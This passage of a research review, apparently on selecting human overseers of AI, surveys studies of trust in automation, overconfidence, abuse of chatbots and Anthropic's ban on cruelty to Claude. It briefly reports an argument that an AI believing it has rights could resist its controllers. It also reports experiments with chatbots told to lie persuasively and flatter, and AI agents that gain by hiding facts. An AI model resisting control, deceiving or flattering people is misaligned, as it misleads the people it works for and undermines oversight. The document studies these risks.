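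Distrust can last even after the machine improves. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet trust fell throughout. One suggested explanation is that people learned early that the advice wasn't worth considering. If so, an overseer who started with a poor version of an AI system might reject a good later version because of her experience rather than her personality.

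Other people trust automated advice very little from the start. In Chung and Yang's (2024) *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, 130 people, mostly in their early twenties, steered a drifting circle with a joystick while an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" about photos from drones. They could accept the announcement or switch screens and check the photos themselves. Most participants (91) adjusted their trust steadily as they saw the detector succeed or fail, while 14 swung widely in how much they trusted it. The remaining 25, whom the researchers called disbelievers, trusted it very little throughout. They checked the photos in 78% of rounds, compared with 51% for the steady group.

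Disbelievers had expected less of automation before the experiment and were somewhat more neurotic, but they did not score significantly higher on all-or-none thinking. Using their model, the researchers estimated disbelievers' starting trust at roughly 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for the steady group. This doesn't fit the explanation that disbelievers start with high trust and lose it when the automation disappoints them. However, all participants had seen the detector make mistakes in practice rounds, so some disbelievers may have lost trust before the measurements began.

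Chung and Yang then trained a computer model to predict which group a person would belong to from seven characteristics. It was right 70% of the time, which is no better than putting everyone in the steady group, since that group made up 70% of the sample. The model did find 88% of the disbelievers in the test group, so it must have misclassified many steady people. The test group contained only about 26 people, and the researchers had chosen the seven characteristics using data from all 130 participants, including those 26, so the model would probably do worse with new job applicants.

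### Confidence in oneself

Whether people use a machine also depends on how well they think they can do the task themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee's dissertation under Moray, covers experiments the two ran in which people controlled a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or left it to the automation. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to take manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

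An overseer who overrates her own accuracy can reject good advice even if she judges the AI correctly. Suppose she knows that an AI is right 90% of the time, but she believes she is right 95% of the time when her actual rate is 80%. She will do the job herself, and accuracy will fall from 90% to 80%. A questionnaire about trust in machines would not detect this problem.

Most of the evidence suggests that overconfidence depends heavily on the task, so one test may not serve for every job. According to Balfe and colleagues, participants in the pasteurisation experiments turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand. In the event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, receiving AI advice was enough to raise people's confidence in themselves. Neither result rules out a general tendency to overconfidence. To find one, researchers would have to compare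 the same people's confidence with their accuracy on several unrelated tasks. Until they do, an employer would learn more by giving candidates 50 cases from the job and asking how many they think they got right than by using a general test.

The largest experiment on this question is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds and learned their scores. In later rounds, an AI or a human analyst gave them advice that was randomly correct or incorrect, and they could change their answer. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores switched 18% of the time.

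Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures skill. People who are good at recognising aircraft have reason to keep their first answer, so this result is not evidence of overconfidence. Horowitz and Kahn also cite 2022 research by Chong and colleagues, which found that low self-confidence is dangerous too, because people blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on a poor AI.

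### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, those who knew a little to rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot to use it sensibly. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. The table shows how often their model predicts that people with different scores would switch after AI advice:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
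|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but it doesn't show that experts use AI sensibly. On the combined measure, the most experienced people switched even less than the least experienced, so the switching rate alone could equally mean that experts are the most averse to AI. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both knowledge questions correctly.

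The paper's appendix has some better evidence. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than spoiling a right answer, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that experience helps people recognise good advice. But the figure covers only people who switched, not those who rejected good advice and kept a wrong answer, so an employer can't use it to tell whether experienced people reject good advice less often.

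### Signallers, soldiers and officers

Balfe and colleagues watched experienced railway signallers in Britain, who oversee automation for a living. Software sets the routes for trains, and the signaller can let it run, override it on part of the track or turn it off. Earlier research had found that signallers rarely turn it off completely but often intervene briefly. The signallers in this study behaved clearly differently from one another, even when conditions at their workstations were very similar.

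The signallers' ratings of the software suggested that understanding what it was doing mattered more than its reliability, although reliability usually matters most in laboratory studies. That makes sense for a system that is already very reliable but doesn't show which route it will set next. An employer could improve understanding with training or a better display. The study counted interventions as disuse of the automation, but some of them probably prevented delays.

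In the study "Black Box Warfare", 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong aversion to the algorithm, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations from the AI reduced this aversion, and trust also varied with individual predispositions. However, reluctance to approve a strike that may kill civilians is not obviously a failing, and a measure of aversion alone can't distinguish it from refusing sound advice.

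Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, an identification task like Horowitz and Kahn's. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers compared two existing groups instead of training one and not the other, and they say they cannot prove training made the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as evidence that training works. Who took part may also have mattered, since West Point selects its cadets and fewer than half of those invited to the study participated.

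Senior officers' trust in AI seems to depend mainly on the system's features. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment, asking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to judge imaginary systems whose features varied at random. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. Rank made only a limited difference. The method is designed to compare systems rather than people, so it might miss the effects of personality.

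An officer's trust in an AI system also doesn't reliably predict whether he will approve its use. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can support using AI technologies they don't trust. Conversely, an officer may trust a system but object to using it for a particular purpose.

Research on AI teammates has the same gap between attitude and behaviour. *Individual Differences as Cognitive Drivers* (Basappa, Weng and colleagues, 2026) addresses how differences between people shape perceptions of trust and aversion towards AI teammates. An employer would also need to know whether people with these perceptions refuse sound advice.

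Okkonen, Laine and Andersson (2025), in *Interplay of Capability and Personality When Cooperating With Autonomy*, measured performance in simulated battles at Finland's Armoured Brigade by counting hits on enemy vehicles and infantry. The participants were 431 conscripts, 37 reserve officer students and 27 officers. Squad and platoon leaders used unmanned ground vehicles controlled by human operators, who sometimes worked openly and sometimes posed as an AI.

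The leaders' scores on a test of reflective thinking were the strongest predictor of hits on vehicles and also predicted hits on infantry. Agreeableness was associated with more hits on vehicles, but also with a greater chance of belonging to the group that never hit any. The results did not depend significantly on whether the vehicle was supposedly autonomous, so the predictors may reflect general tactical ability. The study also did not measure how often anyone rejected good advice from the "AI", so it is not evidence about rejection.

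### National culture

National culture may also affect how readily people switch automation off. Helmreich and colleagues cite research finding that pilots from cultures high in power distance (deference to authority) or uncertainty avoidance (the need for rules and clear procedures) used automation more unquestioningly. Pilots from cultures low in either were more willing to disengage it. That willingness isn't necessarily a fault, because airlines teach pilots to fly by hand in some busy situations, and pilots are supposed to disengage a malfunctioning autopilot.

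An employer should not judge a candidate by national averages. Suppose pilots from one country are, on average, half a standard deviation more willing to switch automation off than pilots from another, which would be a substantial difference between groups. If you drew one pilot at random from each country, the pilot from the first country would be the more willing of the two only about 64% of the time. The averages may also partly reflect airlines' rules and training, which a pilot leaves behind when he changes employer.

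Measuring a candidate's own cultural values might not help either. Chung and Yang asked participants about power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and disbelievers scored about the same as everyone else. Watching how the candidate responds when automation is right and when it is wrong would be fairer and more informative.

### When the sceptic is right

All these studies are useful for hiring only if the employer can tell unwarranted rejection from justified distrust. In the earlier example of overseers A and B, the more cautious one was better when passed errors were costly. How often the AI is wrong matters too. Consider two overseers who each review 1,000 AI recommendations. The trusting one accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. The sceptic accepts 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If a needless refusal costs 1 unit, their mistakes cost:

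| Situation | Trusting overseer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 95% of the time, passed error costs 1 | 130 | 295 |
| AI right 60% of the time, passed error costs 1 | 340 | 260 |
| AI right 95% of the time, passed error costs 10 | 445 | 385 |

If accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting sound advice, the sceptic does better once the AI's accuracy falls below about 71%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she does better if accepting wrong advice does more than 7.6 times as much harm as rejecting sound advice.

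These figures don't include the time spent checking. The detector in Chung and Yang's experiment was right only 62% to 70% of the time, and Balfe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found automation below 70% reliability to be worse than none. The disbelievers had good reason to be suspicious, but they averaged 963 points, compared with 1,082 for the steady group. Checking the photos lowered their scores on the steering task, and their detection scores were not significantly better. They might have scored higher overall than the steady group if the penalty for missing a threat had been more than five points.

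The most useful distrust is selective. The least reliable version of the detector was right in only 8 of its 44 "Danger" announcements, but in 54 of its 56 "Clear" announcements. A good overseer would check nearly every "Danger" and accept most "Clear" announcements, unless a missed threat would be disastrous. Someone who distrusted both equally would waste a lot of effort.

Disagreement with an AI can be reasonable when neither side is obviously wrong. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, note that operators commonly resolve such conflicts by ignoring the machine and using their own judgement. They then miss the chance to learn when they can rely on the machine. An overseer who examines the AI's reasons before overruling it may refuse just as much advice but is more likely to find out when she is mistaken.

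An employer can check whether an overseer's distrust is justified by measuring how often the outputs she refuses are wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time. If 10% of the outputs she refuses are wrong, she is doing no better than someone who refuses at random. If 40% are wrong, she is spotting errors better than chance, and replacing her with someone more trusting might remove one of the few people who can tell when the AI has failed.

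## Traits that predict cruelty or abuse toward AI systems

An overseer can overrule an AI without being rude to it, but many people are rude to machines anyway. In *What's to bullying a bot?*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) counted insults and sexual comments in 283 real conversations with Cleverbot, a public chatbot. They write that users "casually and regularly" abuse chatbots. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collects abuse that real users typed to three systems, one of which was built to carry out tasks rather than chat.

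Neither collection shows how often paid overseers abuse an AI. People may behave better at work, where a manager can read the logs. Anthropic could publish a rate of abuse among its own users, because its Claude models can end abusive conversations. The company has said the vast majority of users will never see this happen, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, notes that the company has published no figures.

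People physically attack robots as well as insulting them. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* mentions violence against robotaxis, security robots and delivery robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, people are more willing to abuse robots than to abuse other people or animals, and bystanders can't be relied on to stop them. Some of this abuse may be closer to sabotage than cruelty, for example if a taxi driver smashes a robotaxi because it is taking his fares.

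### Seeing a mind in the machine

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), Keijsers and Bartneck measured participants' verbal abuse of a virtual robot. Those who thought the robot had less of a mind replied to it more aggressively. The Cleverbot conversations seem to show the opposite, since users were more abusive when the chatbot seemed more human.

Both results could be true. A chatbot that answers like a person gives users more to argue with, and they can insult it while feeling certain that nobody is there. The abuse may also have made Cleverbot seem more human. It builds its replies from things people have typed to it, so an insult may well prompt a humanlike retort. Keijsers and colleagues only observed the conversations, so they could not tell whether the abuse or the humanlike replies came first.

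Overseers have power over an AI, and research has found that feeling powerful makes people more likely to treat other people as less than human. Keijsers and Bartneck therefore prompted some participants to feel powerful, but those participants abused the robot less. Perhaps people see robots as a threat, for example to their jobs, and feel less threatened when they feel powerful. The prompt was brief and took place in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to people who oversee a system for months.

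Some people may see minds in machines more readily than others, but how much of a mind someone sees in one particular robot is not a lasting trait. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* cites a University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans. In it, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. If using a chatbot causes this belief, an overseer's view of the AI could change after she is hired. The survey can't rule out the reverse, that seeing a mind in a chatbot leads people to use it more.

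### Sadism, psychopathy and narcissism

Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024) define sadistic pleasure as gratuitous enjoyment from inflicting pain on others. They treat a mild, non-sexual form of sadism as a trait found in the general population. Psychologists often group sadism with psychopathy (low empathy and impulsiveness), narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to deceive and manipulate), and call the four traits the Dark Tetrad.

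Sadism questionnaires predict cruel behaviour in the laboratory. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus gave participants a chance to kill bugs, and those with high sadism scores volunteered more often. The experiment had 71 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*.

In a second experiment, participants could blast an opponent with loud noise, although he never blasted them. The British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* reports that only the sadists would complete a boring task, crossing out letters in a Latin text, to get the chance. Sadism predicted aggression in both experiments even after the researchers accounted for the other three traits. These results are better evidence than answers about imagined situations because participants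 believed they were hurting something.

Sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism overlap, so it is hard to tell which of them predicts cruelty. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, reports correlations with self-reported sadism of 0.58 for psychopathy, about 0.45 for Machiavellianism and about 0.27 for narcissism. A study that measures only psychopathy may therefore also be capturing the effects of sadism.

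Online trolling, or provoking strangers for fun, is probably the closest well-studied behaviour to abusing a chatbot, since both usually consist of typed messages to a target the abuser can't see. *An exploration of trolling behaviours in Australian adolescents* summarises earlier research on adults, in which psychopathy and sadism strongly and consistently predicted trolling, while narcissism and Machiavellianism were less consistent predictors.

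Trolls want to upset somebody, so a sadist may enjoy abusing a chatbot more if he suspects that it can suffer than if he is sure that it feels nothing. If so, sadism would predict abuse mainly among people who think AI systems may have minds. Researchers could test this by measuring sadism and that belief in the same people.

Two studies from 2026 examined dark traits and machines, but neither was about cruelty. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* found that narcissistic people reported more problematic use of AI, in the whole sample and among men. *Reflecting the Self* looked at how narcissism affects older adults' opinions of warm and cold robots. Neither these studies nor the research on bugs, noise and trolling shows how strongly any dark trait predicts abuse of an AI.

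### What cruelty to an AI reveals about a person

An employer might object to an overseer mistreating an AI because it reveals something about the overseer's character, damages the work or may harm the AI. The evidence for the link to character is indirect. Sadistic people are crueller to bugs and strangers, so they are plausibly crueller to chatbots too, but this doesn't mean that most people who abuse chatbots are sadists.

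Two overseers could type the same insults at an AI, one thinking of it as a faulty printer and the other continuing out of a belief that it can suffer. Only the second has shown a wish to cause pain, but their logs would look identical. If abusers tend to see less of a mind in the machine, as in the robot experiment, many of them will be like the first overseer.

Even if bullying colleagues and abusing an AI were strongly linked, treating AI abuse as a sign of bullying would produce many false accusations. If 50 of 1,000 overseers bullied their colleagues, and 40% of the bullies abused an AI compared with 10% of everyone else, then 115 people would abuse the AI, and 95 of them would not be bullies.

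Abusing robots might also make people crueller over time. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* discusses whether a child who grows up kicking a robot dog would find it easier to kick a real one, or whether robots could be a healthy outlet for aggression. It describes the research as limited because long-term changes in behaviour are hard to trace to one cause.

The inference from cruelty to bad oversight is even weaker. An overseer may swear at an AI because she keeps catching its mistakes, while a polite colleague may approve everything it does. Hostile airline captains got poor ratings for teamwork at first, but their crews made about as many errors as the best crews. To find out whether abusive overseers are worse at the job, an employer would have to compare the abuse in each overseer's logs with the share of the AI's errors that overseer catches.

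### Damage to the work

Abuse could disrupt work even if it revealed nothing about the overseer's character. An overseer who spends ten minutes abusing a chatbot isn't checking its output during that time, and if the chatbot ends the conversation, the task may be left unfinished.

Abuse of a robot may also affect colleagues who see it. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of violence and abuse against a human or a robot, and found no significant difference in how immoral participants considered the two. Workplace bullying can harm witnesses as well as its target, so an office where someone regularly screams at a robot may be unpleasant for everyone. This is plausible, but participants rated short clips of strangers, and the researchers did not measure how well they worked afterwards.

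An employer needs little evidence to forbid abusing AI systems at work, just as it could forbid shouting at office equipment, but it would need much more to reject an applicant because a questionnaire predicts that he might do it.

### Possible harm to the AI

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in the same list as bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced the change on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company says the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose.

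Anthropic enforces its ban on cruel behaviour toward Claude mainly through Claude's ability to end a conversation. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the policy does not explicitly mention model welfare, the idea that an AI system might have interests that deserve protection. But Anthropic gave model welfare as its main reason for introducing the ability in 2025. It said then that it was highly uncertain about the moral status of its models and was looking for precautions that were easy to take in case their welfare matters.

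The argument depends on the precaution placing little burden on people, and users lose almost nothing if they aren't allowed to be cruel for no purpose. Goa reports that Anthropic had also seen Claude Opus 4 produce something like distress when users pushed it towards abuse, and tend to end such conversations when it could. This pattern in the model's output doesn't show whether it feels anything.

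Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks protecting model welfare is a serious mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, he objects mainly to how the company trains Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that says Claude's moral status is uncertain. Suleyman argues that when Claude later expresses the same uncertainty, it is repeating its training, so its statements are not evidence of an inner life.

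He also argues that consciousness very likely depends on biology. He thinks it evolved to help organisms stay alive, and that language models have no such drive. He worries most that a very capable system that believes it may have rights could resist the people in charge of it, and he thinks controlling it "may well be impossible". According to TechSpot, he later answered "Not while I'm around" when an interviewer asked whether Microsoft would protect its own models' feelings.

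Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about itself are weak evidence. Goa reports that one Claude model consistently put its chance of being conscious at 15% to 20%, and there is little reason to trust that number. But discounting those statements only removes one argument that the model is conscious. Suleyman accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled, yet he states flatly that AIs are not conscious, which is more certainty than his argument supports.

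Suleyman's point about control applies to what developers teach a model, but much less to what employers tell their staff. A hospital can forbid radiologists to abuse a scanning tool without training the tool to believe that it has rights. Staff conduct could still affect what models learn, because SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) raises the possibility that developers may train future models on records of how people treated current ones. Even so, an employer can adopt a conduct rule while agreeing with Suleyman about consciousness. It is unknown whether cruelty can harm an AI, and an employer cannot find out by testing applicants.

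### Testing, correcting and shutting down

Any rule against mistreatment has to leave overseers free to do their jobs. Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. An overseer can therefore tell Claude bluntly that its work is wrong and make it start again, and even calling the work rubbish is unhelpful but not really cruel.

The exemption for testing does not cover all adversarial testing, because the *Usage Policy* separately forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block) without prior permission from Anthropic. A company that hires someone for adversarial testing should get that permission first, because otherwise even a conscientious tester could break the policy.

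Outsiders can also find it hard to judge a person's purpose. SmarterArticles describes a project called the AI Torture Chamber, in which someone altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, using a pattern from research on how language models represent pain. The altered model wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." The project's stated aim is to measure what models say and do in such states, but many people who saw the output demanded that the project be shut down.

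The output shows that the pattern changed the model's words, but it doesn't show that anything suffered. Whether the project counts as research or needless cruelty depends partly on what its creator does with the measurements. An employer could avoid most of these disputes by asking testers to write down beforehand what they want to learn and when they will stop.

An overseer must be willing to shut an AI down, and doing so is not mistreatment. In another paper, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel cite research in which people were polite to robots and tried to keep them safe from harm. An employer who selected overseers for kindness to machines could end up with some who hesitate to stop one. Employers could check for this simply by having candidates shut down a simulated system while it displays messages asking them not to.

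## How much the person matters compared with the AI and the working conditions

An employer who wants fewer oversight failures can choose different people, buy a different AI system or change the working conditions. Choosing people is worth the trouble only if differences between them account for a good part of the failures.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, Kaplan and colleagues grouped the causes of trust into those related to the person, the AI and the context they share. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review that adopts these groups, includes under context the riskiness of the task, the workflow and who is accountable.

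All three groups predicted trust significantly, meaning the effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But weak and strong effects can both be significant, so the result doesn't tell an employer where to spend money. The outcome was also trust, rather than whether people accepted the AI's errors. People trusted systems more when they were reliable, but also when they seemed more human, which has little to do with whether their advice is right. The finding about seeming human is also less certain, because *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found that human-like features in several experiments had no effect on trust or had one only under certain conditions.

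As with job insecurity and sabotage, how much the person appears to matter depends on which workplaces researchers study. It is more useful to know how much failures fall when an employer changes one thing, which experiments can measure.

### An assistant that is always wrong

The best recent evidence comes from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

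The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did.

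The first three experiments used 671 students at an American university, and the fourth used adults recruited online. The table shows how often people switched in the last conversation, depending on how the chatbot had done in the first four:

| Experiment | Feedback? | Last question | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the person was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
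| 2 | No | One the person was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the person was confidently right about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | One the person was confidently right about | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One the person was confident about, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how many people it persuaded. In the second experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded as many people as one that had been right four times. In the third, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded slightly more people (48% against 38%), but the difference could be due to chance.

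The third experiment is the fairest test of feedback because the researchers decided at random who received it. The last question was one that each participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so every switch was a mistake. Feedback cut the share of participants who switched to the always-wrong chatbot's answer from 48% to 21%, but it raised the share who switched to the previously reliable chatbot's answer from 38% to 67%.

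Jones and colleagues did not test that last comparison separately, but with about 50 people in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be luck. Feedback taught people to rely on the chatbot according to its record. This protects them from a bad system but exposes them to the rare mistakes of a good one, which is what most employers hope to be using. Accurate weekly feedback that the AI was right may make an overseer worse at catching its next error.

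People noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among participants without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting a false claim did not make people warier of the same chatbot later. Feedback sometimes changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their behaviour. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its advice on the last question.

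Two easy precautions also failed to prevent switching in these experiments, though it might have been even more common without them. All the participants wrote down their own judgement before they saw the AI's, as some employers might ask overseers to do. The instructions in the first experiment warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

The chatbots were instructed to persuade and allowed to lie, and nobody earned extra money for being right. Overseers with their jobs at stake would probably switch less often, and an AI that errs by accident may argue less cleverly for its mistakes. The differences between the groups are therefore more informative than the percentages.

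### A trait and a working condition compared

Students in the first three experiments also completed a questionnaire on how easily they are persuaded, which included a measure of need for cognition. Students one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to the chatbot's answer. Feedback about the always-wrong chatbot, a change in working conditions, lowered switching by 27 points, about seven times as much.

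An effect of 3.9 points corresponds to a selection validity of a little under 0.1. An employer who hired the top half of applicants on need for cognition could expect about 3 points less switching, and one who hired the top tenth about 7. After a correction for testing ten traits, the effect on switching just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the trait's link with changes in confidence remained significant. An effect this small is consistent with the null result among the 50 programming students.

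Switching less often doesn't necessarily show better judgement. The estimate combines conversations in which the chatbot was right with others in which it was wrong, so thoughtful people may sometimes have resisted good advice.

A better test would narrow the gap but not close it. If people's susceptibility to the always-wrong chatbot follows a bell curve, feedback shifted the average person by about three quarters of a standard deviation. To get the same shift using a test with a validity of 0.3, which is higher than that of most personality tests, an employer would have to hire only about one applicant in 65.

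Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first but were no harder to persuade. Confidence in a particular answer did help people who were right to resist the chatbot. Across all four experiments, the researchers' model predicts that 82% of those who were right but 50% confident would give in, compared with 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. This suggests that an overseer's knowledge of the cases she will actually see matters more than whether she considers herself an expert in the field. Confidence alone is a poor basis for hiring, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

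The chatbot's style mattered as well. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message with the recommended answer. It persuaded 17% of them to give up their right answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. But the one-line messages also made people less likely to take good advice and apparently left them unable to tell it from bad. In the early rounds without feedback, these messages persuaded 25% when they were right and 32% when they were wrong, whereas the conversations had persuaded 81% and 48%.

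A chatbot that flattered the participant in its first message had about two and a half times the odds of success, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference. Flattery rates varied a lot between models. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and its successor GPT-5 in 8%. If flattery does make people accept errors, an employer could reduce the problem for every overseer at once by switching to a model that flatters less.

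### Why simulated people are a poor guide to selection

Studying traits is slow because researchers have to find enough people with each one. It is quicker to have a language model play a person with chosen traits, such as an agreeable introvert, as it works with an AI system. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times with any mix of traits.

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with real ones. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the human and the AI, and repeated the scenarios with 290 online participants. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and a starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, a sales agent could gain by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. Because the person and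 the AI had partly conflicting goals, the scenarios are closer to overseeing a system that may not share the overseer's goals than to sharing work with a helpful assistant.

In the simulated job negotiations, personality had the most influence on the results, and the AI's characteristics had little. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable candidates got worse deals. With real people, transparency (meaning that the AI sometimes showed its reasoning to the other party) mattered most, and the participants' personalities had weaker effects.

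Transparency had mixed effects in the negotiations. An AI judge rated the transparent system's communication more highly, but participants felt that they had achieved less and that the AI was less truthful. Seeing the AI's reasoning makes it clear that the AI is an opponent. An overseer may need to see that, but the study did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

The study could hardly have detected an effect of agreeableness, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on it and one scenario had just two of them, so agreeableness may still matter. Extraversion was more evenly spread (118 high and 172 low), so its weaker influence is more believable. The analysis also ranks effects by strength without the usual significance tests. The comparison somewhat favours the AI's transparency over personality, because the researchers could switch transparency fully on or off, while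 most people are neither very extraverted nor very introverted.

The warning about simulations is better supported. A simulated candidate is agreeable because somebody told a language model to act that way, and the model does so consistently. The result shows how the model portrays agreeable people. Real people have moods, habits and other traits, and they react to the machine they are using.

Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 project that repeated 156 psychological experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times too large. If a screening test had a validity of 0.3 in a vendor's simulations, its validity in people might be 0.10 to 0.15.

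Some effects change direction between simulations and real people, so shrinking every simulated result by the same factor wouldn't solve the problem. In the sales scenario, transparency lowered the AI judge's score for truthfulness in the simulations but raised it in conversations with real people. Simulations may still be useful for trying out a test's instructions or finding a scenario that is too easy, but they can't show that the test predicts how people will behave.

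### When the same trait helps with one AI and hurts with another

A trait that is useful with one AI system may be a drawback with another. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 1,258 Americans, each of whom worked with an AI agent for 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's report.

Participants first filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers randomly prompted each agent to behave as if it were high or low in each of the five traits. The person and the agent chatted and edited the same advertisement on a shared screen, but only the person could submit it. The pairs produced 7,266 ads, and about 1,200 other people rated samples of them on the text, the image and how likely the raters would be to click.

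With five human and five AI traits there are 25 possible pairings. For each one, the researchers estimated how the link between the human trait and the quality of the ads changed when the agent was high rather than low in its own trait. Three pairings lowered overall quality after a correction for testing so many:

- Extraverted people with a conscientious agent (p < 0.001).
- Conscientious people with an agreeable agent (p = 0.01).
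- Neurotic people with a conscientious agent (p = 0.049).

Extraverted people wrote better ad text with an extraverted agent, and so did conscientious people and open people with a conscientious one. The researchers also ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which showed them nearly five million times. Ads made by neurotic people with a neurotic agent got more clicks than their quality would predict.

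The p-values show that these effects are probably real, but they don't measure how large the effects are. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release, reports that better text raised the click-through rate by about 7% and cut the cost of each click by about 30 cents. These figures measure what an advertiser gains from better text, whatever produced it, and not the gain from matching personalities. An April version of the paper, however, credits the extra clicks to better images and only the lower cost to better text. MIT Sloan discloses that Ju and Aral co-founded a company developing AI personalisation, so they have a commercial interest in pairing.

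The reported strength of these effects is odd, given how little the agents' behaviour changed. On measures of how the agents wrote, those prompted to be high in a trait differed from those prompted to be low by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. At a difference of 0.15, an agent from the "high" group would show more of the behaviour than one from the "low" group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

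Ju and Aral suggest that the harmful pairings combined a determined person with an agent that did not push back. Their analysis of the chats only weakly supports this. Agreeable agents working with conscientious people pushed back in 0.3% of messages, compared with 0.4% for less agreeable agents, a difference that seems too small to spoil an advertisement. The prompts may have affected something the chat analysis missed, such as how the agents edited the text.

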